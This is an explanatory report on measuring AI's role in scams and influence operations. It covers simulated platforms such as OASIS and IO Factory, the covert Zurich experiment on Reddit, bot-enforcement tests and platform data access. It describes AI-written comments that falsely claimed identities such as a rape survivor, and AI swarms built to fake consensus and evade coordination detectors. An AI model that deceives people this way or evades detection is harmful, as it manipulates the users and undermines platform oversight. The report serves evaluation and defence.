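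Banks and platforms hold more useful records, but neither set is complete. A bank's records show when a customer paid, how much and to which account. They also include payments the bank stopped, such as the retired physician's, which don't appear in loss totals. They rarely include the conversation that led to the payment. A platform can see how many people an account contacted, which languages it used and how quickly it replied, but often can't tell whether anyone paid. Matching the two sets of records would show how many people scammers contact for each victim, and whether that number is changing.

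### The official warnings of late 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organisations worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It did not identify the attackers or say which US agencies they had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

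Both warnings are about breaking into computer systems. They are not evidence that phishing or voice scams against individuals have increased, although stolen data could help scammers personalise their messages.

The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, but that AI had made them faster and more persistent and had cut their costs. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the NCSC's annual review, also predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without changing what attackers want. If fraud develops in the same way, most of the change will be in volume, and evaluators who look only for new kinds of scam will miss it.

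### Data that would show what AI contributed

The most direct evidence would be the scammers' cost per victim, which is their total spending divided by the number of people who pay. Police could calculate it from seized accounts, and researchers could ask insiders, as Gressel and colleagues did. The best comparison would be between similar operations with and without AI in the same year, because wages and police pressure change over time. If those using AI spend much less per victim, they can afford to approach people whom others would ignore.

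The spread of scams across languages is easier to observe from outside. Suppose fraud reports rise from 50 to 75 per 100,000 people in English-speaking countries, and from 20 to 60 in countries whose languages few scammers speak. If the second group had followed the English-speaking trend, it would have reached 30. The other 30 reports could mean that AI removed a language barrier, especially if the increase came soon after scammers adopted AI. Syndicates might instead have recruited people who speak those languages, so researchers would need to check who was doing the work. The insiders said they used AI in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, but all of these have millions of speakers. Icelandic or Estonian would be a better test because syndicates would have fewer speakers to recruit.

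Platforms could also measure the time scammers spend on each target, using the number of conversations an account holds at once, how fast it replies and how many days pass before it asks for money. Estimates of the time AI saves depend on the human baseline. Heiding and colleagues took 34 minutes to research and write an email by hand, while Czybik and colleagues allowed seven minutes, so the same AI performance would appear to save almost five times as much time against the slower baseline.

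A developer can help measure how much its model contributes to scams by treating its own account bans as an experiment. When it bans a scam operation's accounts, it could, where the law allows, give the platform enough information to identify the operation. The platform could then check whether the operation contacts fewer people afterwards than similar operations that kept their access. A lasting drop would suggest the model had made a real difference. If the number of messages recovered within days, the scammers had probably switched to another model or gone back to writing by hand.

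## Simulating a social platform

Persuasion trials and phishing tests measure how one message or conversation affects the person who receives it. An influence operation uses many accounts over many weeks, so its effect also depends on which posts the feed shows, who shares them, and how often the same voter sees the same story. Since researchers can't ethically run such an operation on real voters, some build an artificial platform, fill it with AI models that play the users, and run the operation there. Because the simulation involves no real people, a developer can run it in-house before release, but it provides no evidence of its own about how people react.

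### Why single posts are not enough

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that the main danger is coordination. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to reactions as they happen, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

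Such a swarm could fake a consensus. For example, 40 accounts with different names, histories and writing styles could each mention that they probably won't bother to vote. No single post would break a rule or contain a checkable falsehood, but a voter who reads several may conclude that most people nearby won't vote. Even detectors that look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent might miss this, because a swarm can vary its wording and timing.

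Much of this is projection. The article's historical example is the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI removes some of the limits of such human-run operations, but it may not remove the limit on distribution. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of Mali and Ethiopia, still described swarms in October 2026 as a plausible near-future escalation.

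Schroeder and colleagues also say that simulation "may be the only reliable window" into how swarms behave, since defenders can't see how an attacker's agents make decisions. That goes too far for swarms that run on a commercial model, because the model's developer has the prompts, but it is more convincing for swarms that run on open-weight models.

### How the artificial platform works

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source simulator that can imitate X or Reddit. Each simulated user is an agent, meaning a language model with a persona, a memory and a menu of 21 actions such as posting, following, disliking and doing nothing. A follower network records who follows whom. Each agent also has a set probability of being online for each hour of the day. When an agent comes online, the model receives its persona, its memory and a feed of posts, then chooses an action.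 That action changes what other agents see later.

The feed rule determines which posts each agent sees. The X version ranks posts from followed accounts by likes and matches posts from strangers to the agent's interests, favoring new posts and authors with many followers. The Reddit version uses a formula that Reddit once disclosed, in which a tenfold increase in net upvotes raises a post's rank as much as being 12.5 hours newer. Researchers can swap one rule for another and rerun the same campaign, which nobody outside a platform can do with the real feed.

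OASIS can hold a million agents, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that not all agents are active at once and that not every action requires a call to a language model. In Yang and colleagues' largest run, an ordinary agent had a 1% chance of becoming active at each of 60 time steps, so more than half of the million would never have been active. The run still took up to a week on 24 specialised processors.

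Yang and colleagues tested the simulator against 198 rumours that had spread on Twitter. The simulated rumours reached about the right number of users, with an average error of around 30%, but their chains of reposts were too short. This is a serious weakness for estimating a campaign's harm, because that harm can depend on whether a single post spreads far beyond its first audience.

The agents also followed the crowd more than people do. When a comment started with one dislike, human users in an earlier experiment tended to correct it with likes, while the agents tended to add more dislikes. A campaign that relied on fake dislikes would therefore look more effective in OASIS than it would be on Reddit. These tests used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

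### A campaign inside the platform

The standard version of OASIS gives agents no way to conspire. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) adds private channels and a shared memory so that malicious agents can coordinate. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an entire influence operation. Schroeder, Cha and one other member of that team also co-wrote the swarm article.

IO Factory has three kinds of actor. Civilians are the ordinary users whose beliefs the researchers track. Operators run the campaign's accounts and look like any other user. A manager, which never posts, reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends the operators private instructions. The campaign moves through ten phases, from studying the audience and inventing storylines to posting, amplifying and adapting.

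A post has to pass through five steps before it can change a belief:

1. **Post.** An operator's model proposes a post, and the software publishes it if the current phase allows it.
2. **Visibility.** The feed, or a search, may bring the post into a civilian's view.
3. **Exposure.** If the civilian encounters it and the encounter meets the study's criteria, the software records an exposure.
4. **Judgement.** An AI judge reads the post and rates its relevance, its direction, its persuasiveness and how confident the judge is.
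5. **Update.** A formula turns those ratings into a change in the civilian's belief, which the simulator stores as a score from 0 to 10.

In the simulation, unlike on a real platform, the researchers have a record of every step and can trace any change in belief back to the posts that led to it.

The formula multiplies seven numbers:

change in belief = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Take a post claiming that election officials are corrupt, in a campaign to lower trust in public institutions. The values below are invented.

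| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Persuasiveness of the post | 0.6 | AI judge |
| τ | The civilian's trust in the source | 0.5 | The civilian's simulated state |
| u | How readily this civilian changes | 1 | The civilian's settings |
| r | Weight for repeated exposure | 1 | A decay rule the researchers set |
| λ | Update rate for this belief | 0.1 | The researchers |
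| d | Direction, here towards less trust | −1 | AI judge |
| γ | The judge's confidence | 0.8 | AI judge |

The result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × (−1) × 0.8 = −0.024. A civilian's trust score of 6 therefore falls to 5.976.

If the civilian sees the same post again, r shrinks by a fixed factor each time until it reaches a minimum. With a factor of 0.5 and a minimum of 0.1, the second exposure lowers trust by 0.012, the third by 0.006, and every later exposure by at least 0.0024. A hundred more exposures at the minimum would lower trust by another 0.24, ten times the effect of the first exposure, so the choice of minimum can determine whether repetition matters.

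### Measuring the campaign's effect

Beliefs in the simulation drift even without a campaign, because civilians read and answer each other. Olejnik and colleagues therefore pair every run with a baseline run that has the same civilians, platform, judge and formula, but no operators or manager. They call the difference directional lift:

lift = q × [(active end − active start) − (baseline end − baseline start)]

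Each term is the civilians' average score, and q is 1 if the campaign is meant to raise the score and −1 if it is meant to lower it. If a campaign is meant to lower trust, and average trust falls from 5.0 to 4.5 with the campaign and to 4.8 without it, the lift is −1 × (−0.5 + 0.2) = 0.3. A positive lift always means the campaign moved beliefs in the intended direction.

The main results come from two designs, each with 13 matched pairs of runs. Every run had 10,000 civilians, and the active runs added 1,000 operators. In the first design, one campaign tried to raise both support for eating insects and trust in Russia. In the second, the campaign tried only to lower trust in public institutions.

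| Active runs | Eating insects | Trust in Russia | Lower trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional lift | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.336 |
| Exposures judged, per run | about 495,000 | about 495,000 | about 597,000 |
| Share of those that changed a score | 29.3% | 33.5% | 90.4% |
| Civilians' posts on the topic at the end | 1.0% | 2.9% | 42.6% |

Operators had contact with about half of the civilians in both designs, yet the lift for institutions was about 2.5 times as large, so reach alone is a poor guide to effect even inside the simulator. Post counts are also a poor guide to how far a campaign has moved opinion, since civilians posted about Russia roughly three times as often as about insects, although the two lifts were almost equal.

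Other features make the runs a poor model of most campaigns. The runs had one operator for every ten civilians, a far heavier presence than the contractor's 200 accounts on a large platform. The simulator's score for coordinated posting was 1.000 in every active run, so it can't show whether some ways of organising the accounts would be harder to detect than others. This limits how much the runs can help answer the question Schroeder and colleagues care about most.

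### Why the lifts do not measure persuasion

The size of the lift depends on the update rule, which the researchers chose. If they had set λ at 0.2 instead of 0.1 in the example, the same post would have moved the same civilian twice as far. Doubling λ for everyone would roughly double the lift, even if the model wrote the same posts and the same people saw them.

Human trials could provide a more realistic value, but it would probably be too high for posts in a feed. In a trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted paid readers' views by the equivalent of 0.61 points on a ten-point scale, about 25 times the change in the example.

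The direction of the result is partly built in too. Operators write posts that favour the campaign's goal, the judge identifies which side the posts favour, and the formula moves beliefs towards that side. The formula has no term for forgetting, or for posts that backfire by making readers distrust the sender's cause. A positive lift is a useful test of the software because it shows that the posts got through the feed and that the judge rated them relevant, but some lift was to be expected with 1,000 operators.

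The lifts are statistically significant, but they come from only 13 pairs of runs. More runs would measure the simulator's behavior more precisely but would add no information about voters. The results also don't show that trust in institutions is easier to damage than trust in Russia is to build, because each belief can have its own update rate and the operators in the first design had to divide their effort between two goals.

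Olejnik and colleagues write that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion", and they present IO Factory as a tool for making assumptions explicit and rehearsing defences. A platform could use it, for example, to compare banning the operators before they start amplifying with banning them afterwards. The result would still depend on the assumptions, but both options would be tested under the same ones.

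### The dispute over validation

Many simulations make bolder claims on weaker evidence. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language models played interacting people. In 15 studies, the only evidence that the simulation was realistic was subjective, such as researchers, paid raters or another AI model finding the behaviour believable. Another seven relied mainly on such judgements.

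Larooij and Törnberg propose that, at a minimum, a simulation should be tested on the mechanism it is meant to inform, using data from people, and that the result should hold across several runs. A study of feed algorithms, for example, needs agents that share posts as people do, so showing that its agents write realistic tweets adds little. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), an earlier version of the review, adds that most of the studies based their conclusions on a single run.

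They also warn that a model may produce echo chambers or herd behaviour because it was trained on social science papers that describe them. The simulation would then appear to confirm those papers' findings when it is only reproducing them.

Larooij and Törnberg's search for studies ended in March 2025, before IO Factory existed. By their standard, IO Factory's 13 pairs of runs are a clear improvement, but it has no comparison with human data. The reported runs also used the same model, Gemma 4 31B, to write the posts, play the civilians and judge how persuasive the posts were. Larooij and Törnberg cite evidence that language models tend to favour their own output, and this bias could inflate p in the update formula.

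Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are more optimistic than the review. They cite a test on 70 experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects, after adjustment for measurement error. In another study, a model given transcripts of interviews with 1,052 people predicted their survey answers 85% as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did. Anthis and colleagues conclude that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than raising a false alarm.

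Both sides can be right, because they are largely discussing different kinds of simulation. Anthis and colleagues cite successes in simulating people who answer questions separately, whereas Larooij and Törnberg left such studies out and looked only at agents that influence each other. A model that predicts each person's answer fairly well could still be badly wrong about how a rumour spreads, since a small error in how readily agents share a post compounds with every repost.

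Agents can also be too alike. In a game in which players pick a number from 11 to 20, language models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists this lack of diversity as an unresolved concern. Influence operations often succeed by swaying a small minority, but if simulated voters are too alike, a campaign will tend to sway nearly all of them or hardly any.

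Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as sufficient validation. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper for ICML 2026, calls for shared benchmarks and open data before anyone relies on these simulations for high-stakes decisions.

### Three checks on a simulation

Researchers can start by reproducing an experiment whose result is known. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) used OASIS to add two or four news posts to each 40-post feed and measured how much more the agents engaged with news. They compared the result with a field experiment in which researchers had nudged YouTube into recommending more news. In the field experiment, the share of news in people's viewing rose by 1.36 percentage points for each percentage point of extra news in the feed. The corresponding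 rise in the share of news in agents' engagement was 1.33 points with two extra posts and 1.11 with four.

The agreement is encouraging but less close than it looks. The four-post condition came closer to the human experiment in the amount of news added, but its results matched less well. Watching a video on YouTube is also a different behaviour from liking a post on X. The human study appeared in 2024, so a model's training data might include descriptions of it. A better test would use a human experiment that finished after the model's training data ends, and the researchers would publish the simulated result before seeing the human one.

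The evaluator should then vary the model and the design. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a repeated game in which they could cooperate or cheat. Rewriting the same persona in a different format, such as a table instead of a paragraph, changed the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2. The same kind of change moved it by one point with another model. In a simulated social network, the measured polarisation depended on how strongly like-minded agents were connected and on which agents got the most connections. Ye and colleagues argue that a claim about policy needs much more of this testing than a pilot study does.

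The effect of changing the feed rule is hard to measure because an agent reads the whole feed as one long prompt, and language models are sensitive to where information appears in a prompt. When Li and colleagues moved the two added news posts close to the top of the feed, agents engaged with news about seven times as often. People also favour posts at the top, but some of this increase may come from the order of the prompt, so Li and colleagues advise caution about its size. Researchers could separate prompt sensitivity from a humanlike preference for top posts by shuffling the posts in the prompt and stating each one's position in the feed as a number.

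A reasonable audit of IO Factory would cover four models and three feed rules. With 13 matched pairs of runs for each of the 12 combinations, it would require 312 runs. Olejnik and colleagues have tried the software with other model families, but only in preliminary runs. If one campaign design beat another in nearly all 12 combinations, a platform would have some reason to prepare for the more effective design first. If the ranking kept changing between combinations, the result would mostly reflect the choice of model and feed rule.

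The most demanding check of a simulator is whether it can predict platform data it has never seen. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model can predict how a particular user will comment on a post, which is a stricter standard than whether the comment sounds human. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *PsyMemBehav*, built a larger test from 5.57 million actions by 5,862 users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter. Their data include only occasions when a user did something. Most people scroll past most posts, so a simulator could pass this test and still greatly exaggerate how much attention a campaign gets.

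To validate a simulated campaign, researchers could take a real operation that a platform has already uncovered, give the simulator the accounts and posts from the operation's first two weeks, and have it predict the next eight weeks. They would compare the predicted and actual views per post, the number of users who saw several posts, and, most importantly, how often a post spread far beyond the accounts' followers. The platform would have to supply the view records, including those for posts that almost nobody saw. Accurate predictions would validate only the simulator's model of who sees which posts. Researchers would still need evidence from real people to test the update rule, which determines how seeing those posts changes users' beliefs.

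## Experimenting on live platforms

A live experiment can measure how people scroll, what they share and which accounts the moderators catch, all of which a simulator's designers have to assume. On a live platform, each post competes for attention with everything else in the feed, readers can pass it on to people they know, and the platform may delete it before anyone sees it. But a live experiment can harm people who never agreed to take part.

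Researchers have posted covertly among ordinary users, opened harmless accounts to see whether platforms remove them, and changed the feeds of volunteers. Only covert posting shows AI-written persuasion to people who don't know a study exists.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award the commenter a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post AI-written comments there without telling anyone.

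The researchers describe the design in an unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's history. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas. The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and an AI judge chose one. The researchers say they checked every comment for harmful content.

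| Source of comments | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

Sources differ on the number of comments. The draft, written while the study was still running, covers 1,061 posts. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 comments from an archive the moderators later released. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* gives a total of more than 1,700.

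Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI claimed a personal identity or experience in 43% of the archived comments. It posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The experimenters falsely stated in their instructions to the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers told the moderators about the study on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, asked the researchers not to publish, and told the forum's members on 26 April. In their statement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators wrote that they would have refused permission. They also said the ethics commission had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting it.

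Reddit banned all the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but at first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. It later said its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify it better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. That advice was not binding. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university also says the lead researcher left in September 2024, before starting the study.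 The researchers eventually apologised and decided not to publish.

### Why the Reddit result carries little weight

The main comparison between AI and people is the weakest part of the study, because the researchers randomised only the AI conditions. The 3% figure comes from ordinary users, who chose which posts to answer and may have spent a minute on a reply, while each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts. The researchers also compared the AI with users who had already won at least 30 deltas, which is fairer but still not randomised. The personalised comments ranked above 98% of those users.

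The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone had since deleted them. If the three AI groups were about equal in size, the remaining 478 posts produced roughly 70 deltas, or 15%. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the rate across all 1,061 would be below 7%. That would still be about twice the human figure, but a proper comparison would also have to include human comments on deleted posts.

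A delta is a public gesture on a forum whose members have asked for counterarguments, and it may reflect politeness. Nobody checked what the posters believed a month later. Alpert and Adams (2025) point out in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’* that some of the posters may have been bots themselves. Outsiders can't redo the analysis, because the released archive doesn't show which condition or model produced each comment.

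The comparison between the AI conditions is more reliable. Personalisation added only about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. This is consistent with the small effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found in their much larger trials.

The draft also reports that no user raised concerns that AI had written the comments, and suggests that AI botnets could blend into online communities. But Alpert and Adams report that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, apparently before the moderators went public. A useful study of moderation would have recorded how long each account lasted and how many people it reached before it was removed.

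### Testing whether platforms enforce their rules

Evaluators can test enforcement without trying to persuade anyone. For *Social Media Bot Policies*, Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024), a team based mainly at the University of Notre Dame, put automated accounts on eight platforms in the summer of 2024. The accounts posted the word "test" or similarly harmless material, and the team checked until the end of July whether the platforms acted. The accounts did not interact with other users, and the researchers had consulted an ethics board.

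| Platform | Result |
|---|---|
| X | No action, although its rules prohibit this kind of automation |
| LinkedIn | No action, although its rules prohibit bots |
| Mastodon | No action, although the account did not declare itself a bot |
| Reddit | No action, but the post was in a private forum and broke no rule |
| TikTok | More checks for human users than elsewhere, but no action on an unlabelled AI-made scene |
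| Facebook | Three suspensions, then a successful post that stayed up |
| Instagram | Three accounts suspended; the fourth stayed up |
| Threads | Access lost with the three Instagram accounts; the fourth stayed up after a phone check |

Radivojevic and colleagues conclude that every platform failed to detect and prevent their bots. This is too harsh on Meta, which stopped them three times on Facebook and Instagram, and on Reddit, which had no violation to detect. A single surviving account is also weak evidence of failure, since a platform that catches 80% of such accounts would still miss one in five.

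The Notre Dame accounts also gave the platforms little to detect. A real campaign repeats its messages, coordinates its accounts and annoys people who then report it. The Zurich accounts behaved more like a real campaign, and Reddit removed most of them. The Notre Dame results are therefore evidence that a quiet bot could get onto these platforms in 2024, but they don't show whether the contractor's 200 accounts would last ten weeks.

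Researchers would need about 100 accounts per platform to estimate the share that survive, plus or minus ten percentage points. Running that many coordinated accounts would differ from an influence operation only in purpose, so the test should have the platform's agreement. The accounts could then interact only with each other, and the platform could keep the test secret from its moderators while other staff recorded how long each account lasted.

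### Changing the feeds of volunteers

Volunteers can install a browser extension that changes posts only on their own screens. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), an overview of experimental designs, gives the example of an extension that randomly shows or omits misinformation warnings and records whether people still like and share the posts.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. *Science* published it in 2025 under a different title. The researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. A language model scored political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, a browser extension targeted posts with at least four of these features for a week,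 moving them down the feed in one experiment and adding more of them in another. Each experiment had its own control group.

On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), participants who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did. Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. Anger and sadness also changed while people used the feed, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions after the experiment.

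In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test on Facebook, X and Reddit. For six months, they assigned 9,386 consenting users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, some of which added news or replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties. Together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly.

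These results show that a feed's content can affect political feelings even when nobody is paid to read a particular post. A platform-wide change would probably have a larger effect, because the volunteers' friends kept their normal feeds and the extension worked only on desktop computers.

Neither experiment tested AI-generated content. A follow-up could hide AI-made posts from a random half of volunteers, but the effect might be too small to detect. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study viewed an average of 158 posts a day, and the reduced-exposure treatment removed about 15 hostile ones from view. If one post in 100 were AI-made, hiding them all would remove fewer than two a day. Even if each had as large an effect as a hostile political post, the study would need roughly 90 times as many people to detect the effect. It would also need a reliable way to recognise AI content.

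Adding AI-made posts would create a bigger contrast between the groups. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that could do this within Reddit's older interface. The tool displays invented content only on the participant's screen and intercepts votes and comments on it, so nothing reaches Reddit. This protects other users but prevents researchers from observing a post spreading through a real network.

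Consent doesn't require telling participants exactly what a study is testing. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a custom-built chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

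The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Part of the gap arises because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. If that effect faded as quickly as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' trial, about 0.14 would remain after a month, still four times the effect of stealth persuasion.

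The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. Only a third of the stealth group had encountered the topic, basic income, after five weeks, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested questions to the site, which raised the share to 60% by the end. A test that assigned everyone a conversation about basic income would not have shown how rarely the topic came up. The participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week on any subject, so the result may not apply to people who rely on a chatbot for political advice. It also doesn't apply directly to fake accounts on a social platform, which can start conversations at any time.

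### Whether covert tests are ever justified

The Zurich researchers argued that "an unaware setting was necessary" because real targets don't know that they are dealing with AI, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). This is a serious argument, especially since propagandists can run such tests whenever they like and keep the results to themselves, so defenders know less than attackers. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) suggested that the study might have added little harm if the forum was already full of automated manipulation.

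Bad actors' behaviour doesn't give researchers permission to copy it, just as the existence of scams doesn't entitle a fraud researcher to steal from pensioners to measure how well a scam works. The harm also extends beyond the people who received the comments. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) adds that companies have used earlier scandals to justify restricting research.

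Agreement from a community's representatives can sometimes replace individual consent, as the staff council's did in Czybik and colleagues' phishing trial. Another Retraction Watch reader, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested asking a community, without revealing the details, whether it would accept a general type of deception. The moderators of r/changemyview would have said no, but an expected refusal is not a reason for researchers to skip asking.

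Secrecy is easier to defend in an enforcement test, because warning the moderators would spoil the test and no user has to be deceived. The case for covert posting is weak in persuasion research, because studies with consenting participants can measure much of the effect on individuals, and records of real campaigns can show how messages spread. These methods leave some uncertainty, but the Reddit experiment did little to reduce it.

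### Deciding whether to run a live study

Suppose a developer wants to know whether young voters would believe the contractor's bribery story if they saw it in their own feeds. It should settle these questions before recruiting anyone:

1. Can a consented design answer the question? In this case it mostly can. Volunteers could see a similar story about an invented politician through a tool like Outer Limits. The developer would still need records from real campaigns to learn how far such a story spreads.
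2. Who bears the risk? Volunteers might remember the story after forgetting that it was false. People outside the study also bear some risk. Stray and colleagues' extension collected 196 million items from participants' feeds, which would have included posts by people who had not joined the study. Ethics review of such data is far from routine. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies examined mentioned it.
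3. What will the developer disclose, and when? Before they join, volunteers should learn that some posts will be invented and that the researchers will withhold the details for a fixed period. Afterwards, they should see each invented post again with a correction.
4. Does the platform agree? If the study puts anything on the platform, the developer should ask both the company and the moderators of any community involved. A forum's ban on bots protects its members and should be decisive. A company's objection to an embarrassing but harmless test deserves less weight, though breaking its terms can still have legal consequences.
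5. What stops the study? The developer should write down the triggers in advance, such as an invented post escaping onto the public platform, a volunteer becoming distressed, or a real bribery allegation emerging during the campaign. Someone outside the research team should have the power to end it. In the Reddit experiment, the platform's removal of the researchers' accounts would have been an obvious trigger.

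## Getting platform data and counting AI-generated content

Experiments on live platforms involve a few dozen accounts or a few thousand volunteers. Researchers need platforms' records to measure how much AI-generated content everyone else sees, but most can get only some of those records.

### What researchers can collect

Researchers usually start with an API, which lets software request posts and their details in bulk. TikTok and Meta each run one for research. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested how complete these APIs are. They created one invented user on Instagram during the 2024 US election campaign and another on TikTok around the 2025 German election. Both accounts looked mainly at political content, and the two feeds together recommended more than 4,000 posts. Bekavac and Mayer could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram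 posts through the research APIs.

The Instagram figure is out of date. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the posts the invented user saw. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The 100-follower threshold would exclude only 2.5% of the same posts.

Deleted posts are harder to recover. By early March 2025, 23% of the TikTok posts were no longer public. 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others, and some of the missing posts had already passed a million plays. TikTok also requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever is no longer available, so even a hoax that millions of people watched can disappear from their data within weeks of its removal.

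Neither API returns live streams or Instagram Stories, which usually expire before the data arrives. The APIs also leave out fields that seem to mark posts as AI-generated, although the platforms send such fields to users' browsers. Bekavac and Mayer had to infer what these fields mean from their names. If their interpretation is right, researchers have to work out which posts are AI-generated even when the platform has already classified them.

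Even when researchers get platform data, it can be wrong. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) describes inaccurate and missing video details that probably affected many studies before TikTok appeared to fix the problem in September 2024. View counts can still lag by up to ten days.

Researchers with enough funding can buy access instead. X charged $5,000 a month for one tier of its commercial API, which comes to $60,000 for a year-long study. Paid access provides public posts in larger quantities, but not the private logs of who saw them.

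Users can also donate their data by downloading their own records or installing a browser extension like the one Stray and colleagues used. Donated data shows what real people saw, but volunteers may use social media differently from other users, and a downloaded history may point to posts that no longer exist. With invented users, researchers can avoid losing posts by saving each one as it appears, but the feeds they record are not those of real people.

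### Article 40 in practice

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers who study systemic risks in the EU two ways to get data from very large platforms. They can apply directly to the platform for public data (paragraph 12), or they can be vetted by a national regulator, which then requires the platform to hand over non-public data (paragraph 4). *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) gives exposure logs and moderation records as examples of non-public data. Exposure logs would be especially useful because they would let researchers count what people saw instead of what accounts posted.

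Model developers probably can't use either route themselves, because applicants must be independent of commercial interests. The European Commission (2025) lists this among the conditions for public data, and *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists it among seven criteria for non-public data. The other six require applicants to belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, show that they need it, study systemic risks in the EU and publish their results free of charge. Coimisiún na Meán decides most of the important cases because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

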